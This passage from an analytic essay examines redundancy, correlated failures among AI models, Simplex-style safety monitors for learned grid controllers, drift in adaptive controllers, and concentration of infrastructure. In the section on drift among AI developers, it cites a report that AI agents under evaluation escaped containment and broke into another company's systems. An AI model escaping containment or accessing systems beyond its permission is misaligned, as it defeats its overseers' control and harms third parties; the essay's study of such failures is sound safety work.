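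Two liners came loose, and the flowing sodium pressed them against the underside of the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* estimates that they blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant to two fuel assemblies. On 5 October 1966 nearly 40 per cent of one assembly and about 25 per cent of the other melted. Staff had seen unusually high temperatures in June and August but suspected faulty thermometers. They later decided that the reactor did not need the guides and removed them.

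The accident shows that a part meant to limit a meltdown can cause one. It is weaker evidence against redundancy, because the liners were not a backup for anything. Reviewers could have asked what would happen if a liner came loose, and the temperatures gave months of warning. One case also doesn't show how often safety features prevent accidents.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* objects that Perrow considers no engineering remedy except redundancy. High-reliability researchers think redundancy reduces the effects of tight coupling by giving operators more than one way to succeed, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). Perrow's objection to redundancy leaves out this benefit. Both sides can be right, since a backup can add both complexity and slack.

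### Sagan's three mechanisms

Scott Sagan found that backups had caused problems in the American nuclear arsenal, and he later described three ways redundancy can backfire. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines whether more guards would make nuclear plants safer, but redundancy can backfire in the same ways in a control room.

In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason, such as the ash in the 747's engines. Adding a layer can also introduce a new shared cause. If an AI monitor can send commands to every controller on a network, one fault in the monitor could disable them all.

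Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people leave a task to one another. Suppose one dispatcher checks proposed commands and misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. If two dispatchers check them, and each relaxes enough to miss 40 per cent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, which is more than the single dispatcher missed. An AI monitor can have the same effect if dispatchers assume it will catch whatever they miss.

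Overcompensation means running a system closer to danger because it has a backup. For example, a utility that trusts its AI monitor might load its power lines more heavily.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. Common-cause failure could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. The model was generic, so it shows how the mechanisms could work but doesn't measure them at any real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that owners should think carefully about how many guards to use. They don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, as Sagan acknowledged.

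### When a backup does net harm

Suppose that each layer fails in a share p of dangerous situations, and that a share β of those failures has a cause that disables every layer. Two layers then fail together with probability

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose each of two layers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If 10 per cent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, that chance is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, about eleven times as high.

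| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10 per cent of failures share a cause | Reduction from the last layer added, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | – |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 in 1,000 | 0.0089 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.001 in 1,000 | 0.00008 |

Adding a second layer lowers the chance of failure by about 0.009 per dangerous situation, so it does net harm if it creates equally serious accidents at a higher rate than that. The margin is generous, since overcompensation alone would cancel the benefit only if the owner made dangerous situations about nine times as common. A third layer has almost no margin, because the shared causes of failure affect it too.

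The comparison is less favourable for a layer that acts all the time. If dangerous situations arise once a year, the second layer prevents about 0.009 accidents a year. A layer that decides every five minutes whether to change the grid's settings makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If one decision in 10 million causes an accident, the layer adds about 0.01 accidents a year, slightly more than it prevents. Perrow's objection is therefore strongest against a layer that intervenes constantly to guard against something rare, and weak against one that stays idle until needed, provided staff test it often enough to know it still works.

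### Programs written by separate teams

These calculations depend heavily on β, and engineers once hoped that having separate teams write each version of a program would make it negligible for software. Knight and Leveson, who later developed STAMP, tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

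The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed together, so a common teacher was not the explanation. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and accounted for only one of them.

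Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small problem, and that more versions might still achieve the reliability a project needs. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained of inaccurate statements about their work.

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee had given a mathematical reason to expect the result. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails in a particular situation. If some situations are harder than others, θ varies, and two separately written programs both fail with probability

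P = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose that two programs each fail in 0.1 per cent of ordinary situations and 50 per cent of hard ones, and that 1 per cent of situations are hard. Each program then fails in about 0.6 per cent of all situations. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one joint failure in about 28,000 situations, but the true figure is about one in 400, because the same situations are hard for both programs, even though neither developer copied the other's work.

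### Errors that AI models share

AI can now write the separate versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, more than half failed on exactly the same cases.

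Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, though the worst groups failed 419 times. Ron and colleagues call this reduction the strongest evidence to date for the method. But the average overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two good programs can easily outvote it.

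*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24 per cent when all five came from one model. Failures were also more strongly correlated on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. This is discouraging for power grids, where operators need backups most in extreme conditions.

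Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others.

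*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not reveal which one. Including weak models can be enough to pull a vote below the best model's score. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, which is stronger evidence that they share errors.

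Grid operators often average several forecasts, and correlated errors reduce the benefit. If three forecasters make equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

√[(1 + 2ρ) / 3]

Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 42 per cent if their errors are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 among three language models on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, averaging would reduce the error by only 8 per cent. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, and at 0.2 the reduction would be 32 per cent.

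None of these studies tested learned controllers of physical equipment, so they provide no value of β for a grid, but the reason for the correlation probably applies there too. If a utility trains a controller and its AI monitor in the same simulator, both will be unprepared for whatever the simulator leaves out. Separate data, sensors and methods should help, but the utility could hardly prove that they had helped enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence where software must be extremely reliable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two layers fail together less than once in 10,000 dangerous situations, the utility would have to observe about 30,000 such situations without a joint failure, which would take 2,500 years at one a month.

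An AI monitor can still be worth having if it only warns staff or sends a command to another program for checking, because a false warning wastes a few minutes but doesn't disturb the grid as a mistaken override can.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

Engineers can also back up a learned controller with something much simpler. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of learned components are vulnerable to the same design faults, which is why many engineers prefer a backup that works differently. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. It has three parts:

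- A high-performance controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe.
- A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A monitor decides which controller is in charge.

Engineers first work out the safe region, the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the system within its limits. The monitor lets the learned controller act as long as its next action cannot take the system out of this region. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over.

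The line from the discussion of takeover, with its limit of 160 megawatts and conventional controls that need five minutes to respond, is a simple case. If x is the present load and r is how fast it could rise, in megawatts a minute, the safe region is

x + 5r ≤ 160

When r is 1, the monitor must switch at 155 megawatts, the limit calculated earlier. Engineers don't need to know why the learned controller calls for a higher load, because the rule depends only on the line and the safety controller.

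This is a good answer to the problem of shared errors because the safety controller has no training data, so it can't have learned the same false pattern as the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends such enforcement during operation because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues applied a version of Simplex to mobile robots that follow a path. It kept the robots safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when a learned controller was driving. A grid's safe region is harder to work out because a grid has no simple safe action, whereas a robot can usually stop and an F-16 can usually climb.

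A safety filter makes a smaller correction. It leaves the learned controller in charge but changes each command u to the nearest safe one:

minimize (u − u_learned)², subject to the system staying in the safe region

If the line carries 153 megawatts and the learned controller asks for 5 more, the filter allows 2.

### Wrong limits and frequent switching

Any proof that the safety controller works depends on the figures it assumes. If the load on the line can rise by 2 megawatts a minute on a hot afternoon, the monitor should switch to the conventional controls at 150 megawatts. If it switches at 155, the load will reach 165 before those controls respond, and the line may disconnect. On a mild day, when the load rises by no more than 0.2 megawatts a minute, the 155-megawatt limit leaves 4 megawatts of capacity unused.

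Jäger and colleagues try to avoid both errors by recalculating the safe region during operation and choosing among several safety controllers. Their method should let the learned controller do more when conditions are easy. But it also makes safety depend on how accurately the software estimates current conditions, so some of the complexity that engineers removed from the backup returns in the monitor. A faulty sensor that feeds both the learned controller and the monitor is another way both can fail together, even if the monitor's rule is simple.

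Frequent switching is another problem. Suppose the learned controller raises the line's load by 2 megawatts a minute to earn more, the safety controller lowers it at the same rate, and control switches between them at 155 megawatts. The load then moves up and down between 154 and 156, and control switches 1,440 times a day. Each switch may wear equipment and disturb other controllers nearby. Safety filters can cause a similar effect, which Jäger and colleagues call chattering.

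The usual remedy is to make it harder for the learned controller to return. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that returns control to the learned controller only when the system is safe and stable. For the line, the rule might require ten minutes below 150 megawatts. This prevents rapid switching, but the less efficient controller stays in charge for longer.

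Some designers would rather avoid unnecessary takeovers. In Neural Simplex, the safety controller sends limited information to the learned one, and *Synergistic Simplex* goes further by letting the learned and safety parts cooperate in interpreting sensor data. This can improve performance, but each new connection also gives a fault in one part a way to affect the other. A learned controller that earns more by using the line fully will spend much of its time near the line's limit. The safety filter then becomes part of normal operation, as in Sagan's overcompensation, and a fault in it is likely to have an immediate effect.

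The most serious danger on a grid comes from many overrides acting together, as in the earlier example of home batteries that all disconnect at once. Learned controllers that all return to conventional settings under the same condition could have the same effect, even if each fallback is safe for its own street. Engineers can make the fallbacks gradual and stagger them, but someone must first collect every owner's rules.

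## Whether adaptive controllers drift toward the limits of safe operation

Engineers set a controller's limits based on what they know about the grid at the time. Over the years, customers install new equipment, engineers retrain the controller, and some controllers adjust themselves. Any of these changes can use up a safety margin long before something goes wrong. Safety researchers call this gradual loss "drift", and their theories of it come from studying organizations.

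### How organizations drift

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that managers push for lower costs while staff look for easier ways to do the job, and that both pressures move work towards the safety boundary. Backup protection hides this movement because breaking one of several defences has no visible effect.

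One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. The people in charge of harbours, cargo, passengers and timetables had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He wrote that this accident, Bhopal and Chernobyl resulted from a systematic migration under cost pressure, not a coincidence of independent failures. Perrow also thought that neither Bhopal nor Chernobyl was a system accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the migration in a simulation, but the simulation is based on Rasmussen's description, so it shows only that his account is consistent.

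Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains drift without relying much on cost. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). The written rules required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews regularly went in first. They also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used an identification code meant for flights outside Iraq. The day's flight orders gave few details of the helicopters, and a controller on a radar plane did not tell the fighter pilots about them, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*.

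Each group had adapted the rules to its own work over about three years, and nothing had gone wrong. Snook called this slow departure of everyday practice from the written procedure practical drift. The drift became deadly when the groups suddenly depended on each other and each assumed the others were following the original rules. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, applied STAMP to the same accident and examined the lack of control at every level of command.

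The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a space shuttle problem that engineers knew about and discussed openly. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design allowed no erosion of the seals. When the seals eroded but the shuttles returned safely, engineers and managers gradually came to see erosion as acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Some managers described erosion through a third of a seal's radius as a safety factor of three. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the seals fail. By then, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven astronauts died.

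All three theories are about people. Rasmussen's workers want to spare themselves effort, Snook's crews lose track of why a rule exists, and Vaughan's engineers persuade one another that the evidence is reassuring. A controller doesn't get tired or give in to colleagues, but it can lose safety margin in other ways, depending on whether and how its parameters change.

### A fixed model on a changing grid

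A model that never changes can become unsafe when the grid around it changes, a problem known as distribution shift. Suppose a program keeps 600 megawatts in reserve, three times the typical forecast error of 200 megawatts. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve about once in 740 days. If new data centres then raise the typical error to 300 megawatts and the reserve rule stays the same, the reserve falls short about once in 44 days.

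Lockdowns in the spring of 2020 abruptly changed how people used electricity. David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude later showed with French data that demand forecasts fitted to earlier years lost accuracy, and that methods which kept adapting did better. Adaptation can therefore correct drift as well as cause it. But this change was sudden and hard for forecasters to miss, so it doesn't show how well utilities notice slow ones.

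### A model retrained on its own quiet record

Retraining can reduce a margin even if the grid stays the same. Suppose that a grid starts with a reserve of 10 per cent of demand, and that the program managing it cuts the reserve by a twentieth after every cycle without a shortage. After n quiet cycles,

reserve = 10 × 0.95ⁿ per cent

The reserve is 6.3 per cent after nine cycles and 5.99 per cent after ten. The grid could survive a rare event that requires 6 per cent after the ninth cycle, but the same event causes a blackout after the tenth. After 20 cycles the reserve is 3.6 per cent.

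A record without the rare event does little to justify these cuts. If the event has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in each cycle, there is an 82 per cent chance that it will not occur in ten cycles. Ten cycles without the event rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only probabilities above about 26 per cent per cycle.

A learned controller can start cutting reserves without anyone programming it to do so. Suppose engineers reward it for saving money and penalize it for shortages. If its data contain no shortages, smaller reserves will appear to save money without adding risk. This is close to the false reassurance that Vaughan described, but it can happen much faster. A committee that reviewed reserves once a year would take ten years to make ten cuts, while software retrained every week would take ten weeks.

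Adaptive controllers can also drift in the way Snook described. A car-charging program might learn that a neighbouring battery always absorbs sudden changes in voltage, and begin to charge cars more abruptly. This works until the battery's owner retrains its controller or takes the battery out of service. Both companies' documents could still describe the behaviour that engineers originally approved.

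### A controller that adapts continuously

An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters while it runs, so it can drift without anyone retraining it. Suppose that a controller corrects the voltage on a street by sending commands to a battery, and that each unit of command really changes the voltage by 2 volts. The controller doesn't know this figure and keeps its own estimate, θ. To remove a deviation, it divides the deviation by θ and sends that many units. After each command u, it corrects its estimate:

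change in θ = −γ × e × u

The error e is the predicted change in voltage minus the measured change, and γ sets how fast the controller learns. Because the formula multiplies the error by the command u, the controller learns very little from small commands. Control engineers say that inputs must be "persistently exciting", meaning they must keep varying enough to show how the equipment responds.

On a quiet day the commands might be only 0.05 units, which change the voltage by 0.1 volts. Suppose a slightly sticky meter misses 0.06 volts of every change and reports 0.04. The estimate θ then moves slowly from 2 towards 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. The controller's predictions match the meter better as its estimate gets worse, so it would appear to be improving in a log of prediction errors.

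The danger appears suddenly. Every correction multiplies a deviation by

1 − 2/θ

With θ at 2, one correction removes the deviation. At 1.05, each swing is about 90 per cent as large as the last, so the swings die away, but at 0.95 each is about 11 per cent larger than the last. If γ is 0.02 and the controller acts every five seconds, θ falls from 2 to below 1 in about two days.

If a disturbance of 5 volts arrives when θ is 0.8, the controller sends 6.25 units, which change the voltage by 12.5 volts and leave it 7.5 volts off in the other direction. Such a large command also gives the controller a lot of information, so a single update raises θ to about 1.7. The next swing is only about 1 volt, the voltage settles, and θ begins to drift again. Engineers call this pattern bursting, and Brian Anderson analysed it in 1985. It matches the behaviour of the early adaptive controllers that Williams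 and Yampolskiy cite.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By about 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive designs were stable. The proofs assumed that the engineers' model of the equipment had the right form and that only its parameters were unknown. Charles Rohrs and three colleagues tested what happened when this assumption was slightly wrong, and published the work in full in 1985.

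The simulated equipment had a main response time of one second and two much faster lags, each about a fifteenth of a second, which an engineer would normally ignore. A controller with a fixed gain (the strength of its response to an error) stayed stable up to a gain of about 17. The adaptive controllers did not keep their gain below this limit. When the input contained an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second, the gain rose until the system became unstable. At that frequency, the ignored lags delay each correction so much that it pushes in the wrong direction. A small persistent disturbance could also make the gain drift upwards until the system became unstable.

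Rohrs and his colleagues concluded that engineers could not confidently use the adaptive methods of the day on real equipment, which always has some fast behaviour that the model leaves out. The control theorist Karl Åström replied that much of the trouble came from inputs that carried too little useful information. The explanations are compatible, and engineers responded to both. They now often stop adaptation when the error is no larger than the measurement noise, pull parameters slowly back towards trusted values, or keep them within fixed bounds.

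### The X-15 crash of November 1967

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had to move much further in thin air than in dense air, so no single gain suited the whole flight.

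One of the three X-15 aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then held it at that point, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) calls "the verge of instability". Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two. But the gain sometimes rose too far in flight, and the aircraft's motion then grew instead of dying away. Pilots also generally did not notice when electronic parts failed, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for the failures. Bainbridge later warned that automatic control can hide faults in this way.

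On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off on the controller's 65th flight (Barshi, Statler and Orr, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A bomber releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | An experiment's motor arcs at about 90,000 feet and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts rocking the wings for an experiment and tilts them too far, and the nose begins to turn slowly to the right |
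| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin upside down and diving |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft breaks up |

Investigators broadly agree that the oscillation prevented a recovery from the dive, but they disagree about how much of the accident to attribute to the controller. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the oscillation then created the forces that destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. Switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to, would probably have prevented the oscillation. The original accident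 board speculated that Adams was prone to disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected him during the climb or the experiments, but that leaves open whether it did later in the flight.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the crash by cutting the effectiveness of one control surface by 80 per cent. Their model reproduced most of the events, but not the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault, and they concluded that the X-15 would have completed all its flights safely with that controller. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because they assumed that the electrical fault caused the 80 per cent loss, and they tested the new controller on a failure they already knew about.

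The crash is weak evidence that a controller's parameters drift, because the MH-96 approached the limit of stability by design. It is better evidence of organizational drift. NASA (2015) reports that the motor had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and that designers assumed it would be safe on every flight. Staff had come to see an experimental aircraft as routine. The crash also fits Perrow's definition of a system accident fairly well, since several faults interacted within minutes and neither the pilot nor the ground staff understood them in time. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate, but this seemed harmless by itself.

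### Drift among AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that companies developing advanced AI show the conditions that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They list four:

- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Companies treat earlier releases without a disaster as evidence that the next one will be safe.
- Warnings do not reach the people who decide on a release.
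- Companies write and carry out many of the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

The paper is conceptual, and its authors acknowledge its limits. They chose well-documented accidents, which can show how organizations drift towards disaster but not how often. They also acknowledge that revised safety policies could reflect learning as easily as decline, since "consistency is not proof". They cite OpenAI's report that, in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. This shows that containment failed, but not that standards had slipped beforehand.

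Barkett and colleagues' argument is about AI laboratories. It applies to a power grid only indirectly, because a utility that buys a model depends partly on its supplier's tests. They also propose a useful way to tell learning from drift, which is to check whether changes to a company's rules follow new safety information or competitors' moves. A utility could apply the same test by recording why it relaxed each limit and checking whether the reasons were new measurements or budget targets.

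### What fixed limits can prevent

An optimist can reply that software is easier to protect from drift than people are. A program that keeps the reserve from falling below 6 per cent will apply that limit the same way on the thousandth cycle as on the first. It can also record its margin every few seconds, and engineers can limit how far it adapts. On the street with the sticky meter, keeping θ between 1.5 and 3 would have made each swing at most a third as large as the last.

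NASA took this approach with its Space Launch System, a large rocket. A conventional controller with fixed gains provides most of the control, and a simple adaptive part raises or lowers its response. Engineers tied the design to established measures of stability and tested it on a fighter aircraft that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. They included the adaptive part for safety, because a review of launches from 1990 to 2002 suggested that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40 per cent of the failures caused by other malfunctions.

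Rasmussen's work also supports the optimistic view. He thought the most promising way to prevent drift was to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible. He suggested that working close to a known boundary could be safer than requiring a large margin, which people under pressure tend to gradually reduce.

This is a strong reply to the reserve example, where a floor of 6 per cent solves the problem completely as long as 6 per cent is the right figure. But the right figure can change, and a tight bound that prevents harmful drift also prevents useful adaptation. If the loss of a line makes the voltage on the street more sensitive, so that each unit of command changes it by 7 volts, θ should rise to about 7. The upper bound holds it at 3, so each swing is a third larger than the last.

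People can also change the limits. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's engineers originally gave it little authority, but during development they increased how far it could move the tail and let it rely on a single sensor. MCAS could not adapt, so people made these changes, and each came with an assessment that it was acceptable. Fixed limits on a learned controller therefore shift part of the problem to the people who can edit them, who face the same cost pressures Rasmussen described.

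### Monitoring that could detect drift in time

A count of accidents or shortages reveals drift too late. A better measure is the smallest margin in each cycle. In the earlier example, if the grid never uses more than 4 per cent of demand from its reserve, this margin shrinks by two-thirds over ten cuts, from 6 percentage points to about 2, without causing a shortage.

Engineers can also test each new version against a fixed set of rare events before installing it. If that set includes the event that requires 6 per cent, the program can't make its tenth cut. The set has to come from engineering studies as well as the recent record, which may contain no rare events.

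The choice of baseline matters as much as the test. A rule that no version may differ from the previous one by more than 10 per cent would allow cuts of 5 per cent indefinitely. If engineers instead measured the change from the version they originally approved, the same rule would block the third cut. CISA and its partners suggest that owners might eventually replace fixed safety thresholds with anomaly-detection software. If engineers keep retraining that software on recent data, it could learn to treat a slowly shrinking margin as normal.

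For a fixed forecasting model, small errors in the same direction are an early sign of drift. Industrial engineers detect them with a running total:

S ← max(0, S + e − k)

Here e is the day's forecast error and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose that errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, and that the forecast starts to run 100 megawatts too low. With k at 50 and an alarm when the running total S reaches 500, staff learn of the problem after about 10 days. Waiting for a single error above 300 megawatts would take about 44 days on average. The running total would also give slightly fewer false alarms, about one every two and a half years, provided that one day's error doesn't affect the next.

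Prediction errors don't help detect the sticky meter problem, because they shrink as θ becomes less accurate. Engineers would have to check whether recent commands were large enough for the controller to learn from, and stop it adapting when they were not. They could also send an occasional test command. With θ at 0.8, the controller would predict that a one-unit command changes the voltage by 0.8 volts, but the meter would show a change of 1.94 volts. The test would reveal the fault at once, though it would cause a small disturbance to customers.

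Snook's kind of drift is the hardest to detect, because each owner's records can look normal. A grid operator could look for it by checking whether batteries, chargers and data centres respond according to the rules their owners have filed, and by rehearsing a disturbance with all of them connected. This requires access to other companies' equipment, and the authority to demand it may not exist, as in the case of the Virginia data centres.

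## Whether dispersing infrastructure reduces the damage

Even good monitoring will miss some combinations of faults, particularly where nobody has the authority to inspect other companies' equipment. The harm then depends on how many people and services rely on whatever fails. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued that societies should limit this harm by making vulnerable targets smaller.

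### Perrow's case for smaller targets

The book covers natural disasters and terrorism as well as industrial accidents. Perrow assumed that organizations would sometimes fail to prevent each of these, and he identified three kinds of concentration that make the damage worse: energy (including explosive and toxic materials), people living in risky places, and economic and political power. He thought powerful companies could weaken the rules that would otherwise keep hazardous stocks small and away from cities.

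A railway tank car can carry 90 tons of chlorine. Stronger cars and better track help prevent leaks. Smaller shipments and routes around cities reduce the number of people a leak can reach, whether a derailment, a tornado or a bomb causes it. Stockton (2007), in a review also titled *The Next Catastrophe*, compared these proposals with the US government's plan for freight railways. The plan included secure storage and faster movement of toxic cargo, but not smaller shipments or routes around cities.

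Perrow wanted prevention to continue alongside dispersal. He also warned about choke points, where a large system depends on one small part. For example, a power station in Missouri burned 16,000 tons of coal a day, and all of it came from Wyoming over a single railway bridge.

### Large but decentralized

Perrow did not think that all large systems were dangerous. He admired the North American power grid as it worked before the 1990s, when about 150 control centres coordinated more than 3,000 utilities without a central authority. The utilities had voluntarily connected their networks so that they could help each other in emergencies. They also paid for shared research and followed common technical standards. Perrow distinguished this arrangement from a merely fragmented one, such as American road transport, where no body had the power to make cities and car makers cooperate.

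Perrow even hoped that learning software would help. The engineer Massoud Amin had proposed putting "intelligent agents" in generators and transformers to act locally, cooperate and adapt with experience. Perrow wanted the industry to invest in such devices, but he also wanted stricter regulation because the energy company Enron had exploited an automated system in California. In May 1999 an Enron trader scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a line that could carry 15. The state's system responded by offering to pay suppliers to relieve the congestion. The price of electricity rose 70 per cent that afternoon, and Enron made $10 million. The software worked as intended, but its designers had assumed that suppliers would be honest.

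Perrow blamed deregulation for making the grid more concentrated and more fragile. Between 1992 and 2000 the ten largest investor-owned utilities increased their share of all investor-owned generating capacity from 36 to 54 per cent, and companies began sending more power over long distances. Major outages rose from 41 in the first half of the 1990s to 58 in the second. This rise is weak evidence for his claim, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the underlying rate had not changed. Demand also grew much faster than capacity during the decade, which could explain some of the increase.

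Perrow's 1984 chart classed the grid as linear. By 2007 he was describing it as both interactively complex and tightly coupled, but he still thought that normal accidents on it were rare.

### What is concentrated today

Data centres are the clearest case of geographic concentration. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that northern Virginia had 13 per cent of the world's reported data centre capacity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that nearly half of American capacity was in five regional clusters. Both figures cover all computing, not just AI. This concentration helps explain how one damaged line in Virginia could lead to the loss of 3,800 megawatts of demand in July 2026.

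A few companies also host much of the software. In 2025 Britain's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure. No official body appears to publish comparable figures for grid-control software or for the AI models that utilities use.

The best figures for home equipment come from a 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, a trade association. DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers could each remotely control well over 3,000 megawatts of solar inverters in Europe. Engineers plan the continental European grid to survive a sudden loss of about 3,000 megawatts, so a faulty update from one supplier could cause a larger loss than the grid is planned to survive on a sunny day.

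Amazon's cloud failure of 20 October 2025 showed that a supplier can spread out its equipment and still have it fail together. By Amazon's account, separate copies of a program in three zones of its Virginia region maintained the internet addresses of a database service. One copy fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over the current one, just as another copy was deleting old sets. The deletion left the database with no address, and the disruption to services that depended on it lasted about 15 hours.

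Perrow thought this kind of redundancy was safer than an idle spare, because copies in constant use don't decay unnoticed. The Amazon failure suggests that constant use doesn't protect copies from a mistake in how they work together. Security rules still limit what grid operators can run in the cloud, so they are less exposed to such failures than banks or shops.

### One large site or ten small ones

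Suppose that a company controls 1,000 megawatts of home batteries from one computing site, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. It could instead use ten sites that control 100 megawatts each and have the same chance of failing. The expected loss is the same:

one site: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 megawatts

ten sites: 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 megawatts

The chance of losing everything is very different, provided that the sites fail independently.

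| Arrangement | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing all 1,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent sites | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Ten sites, with 10% of each site's failures shared by all | 8.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten sites, with every failure caused by a fault in the same controller | 1% | 1% |

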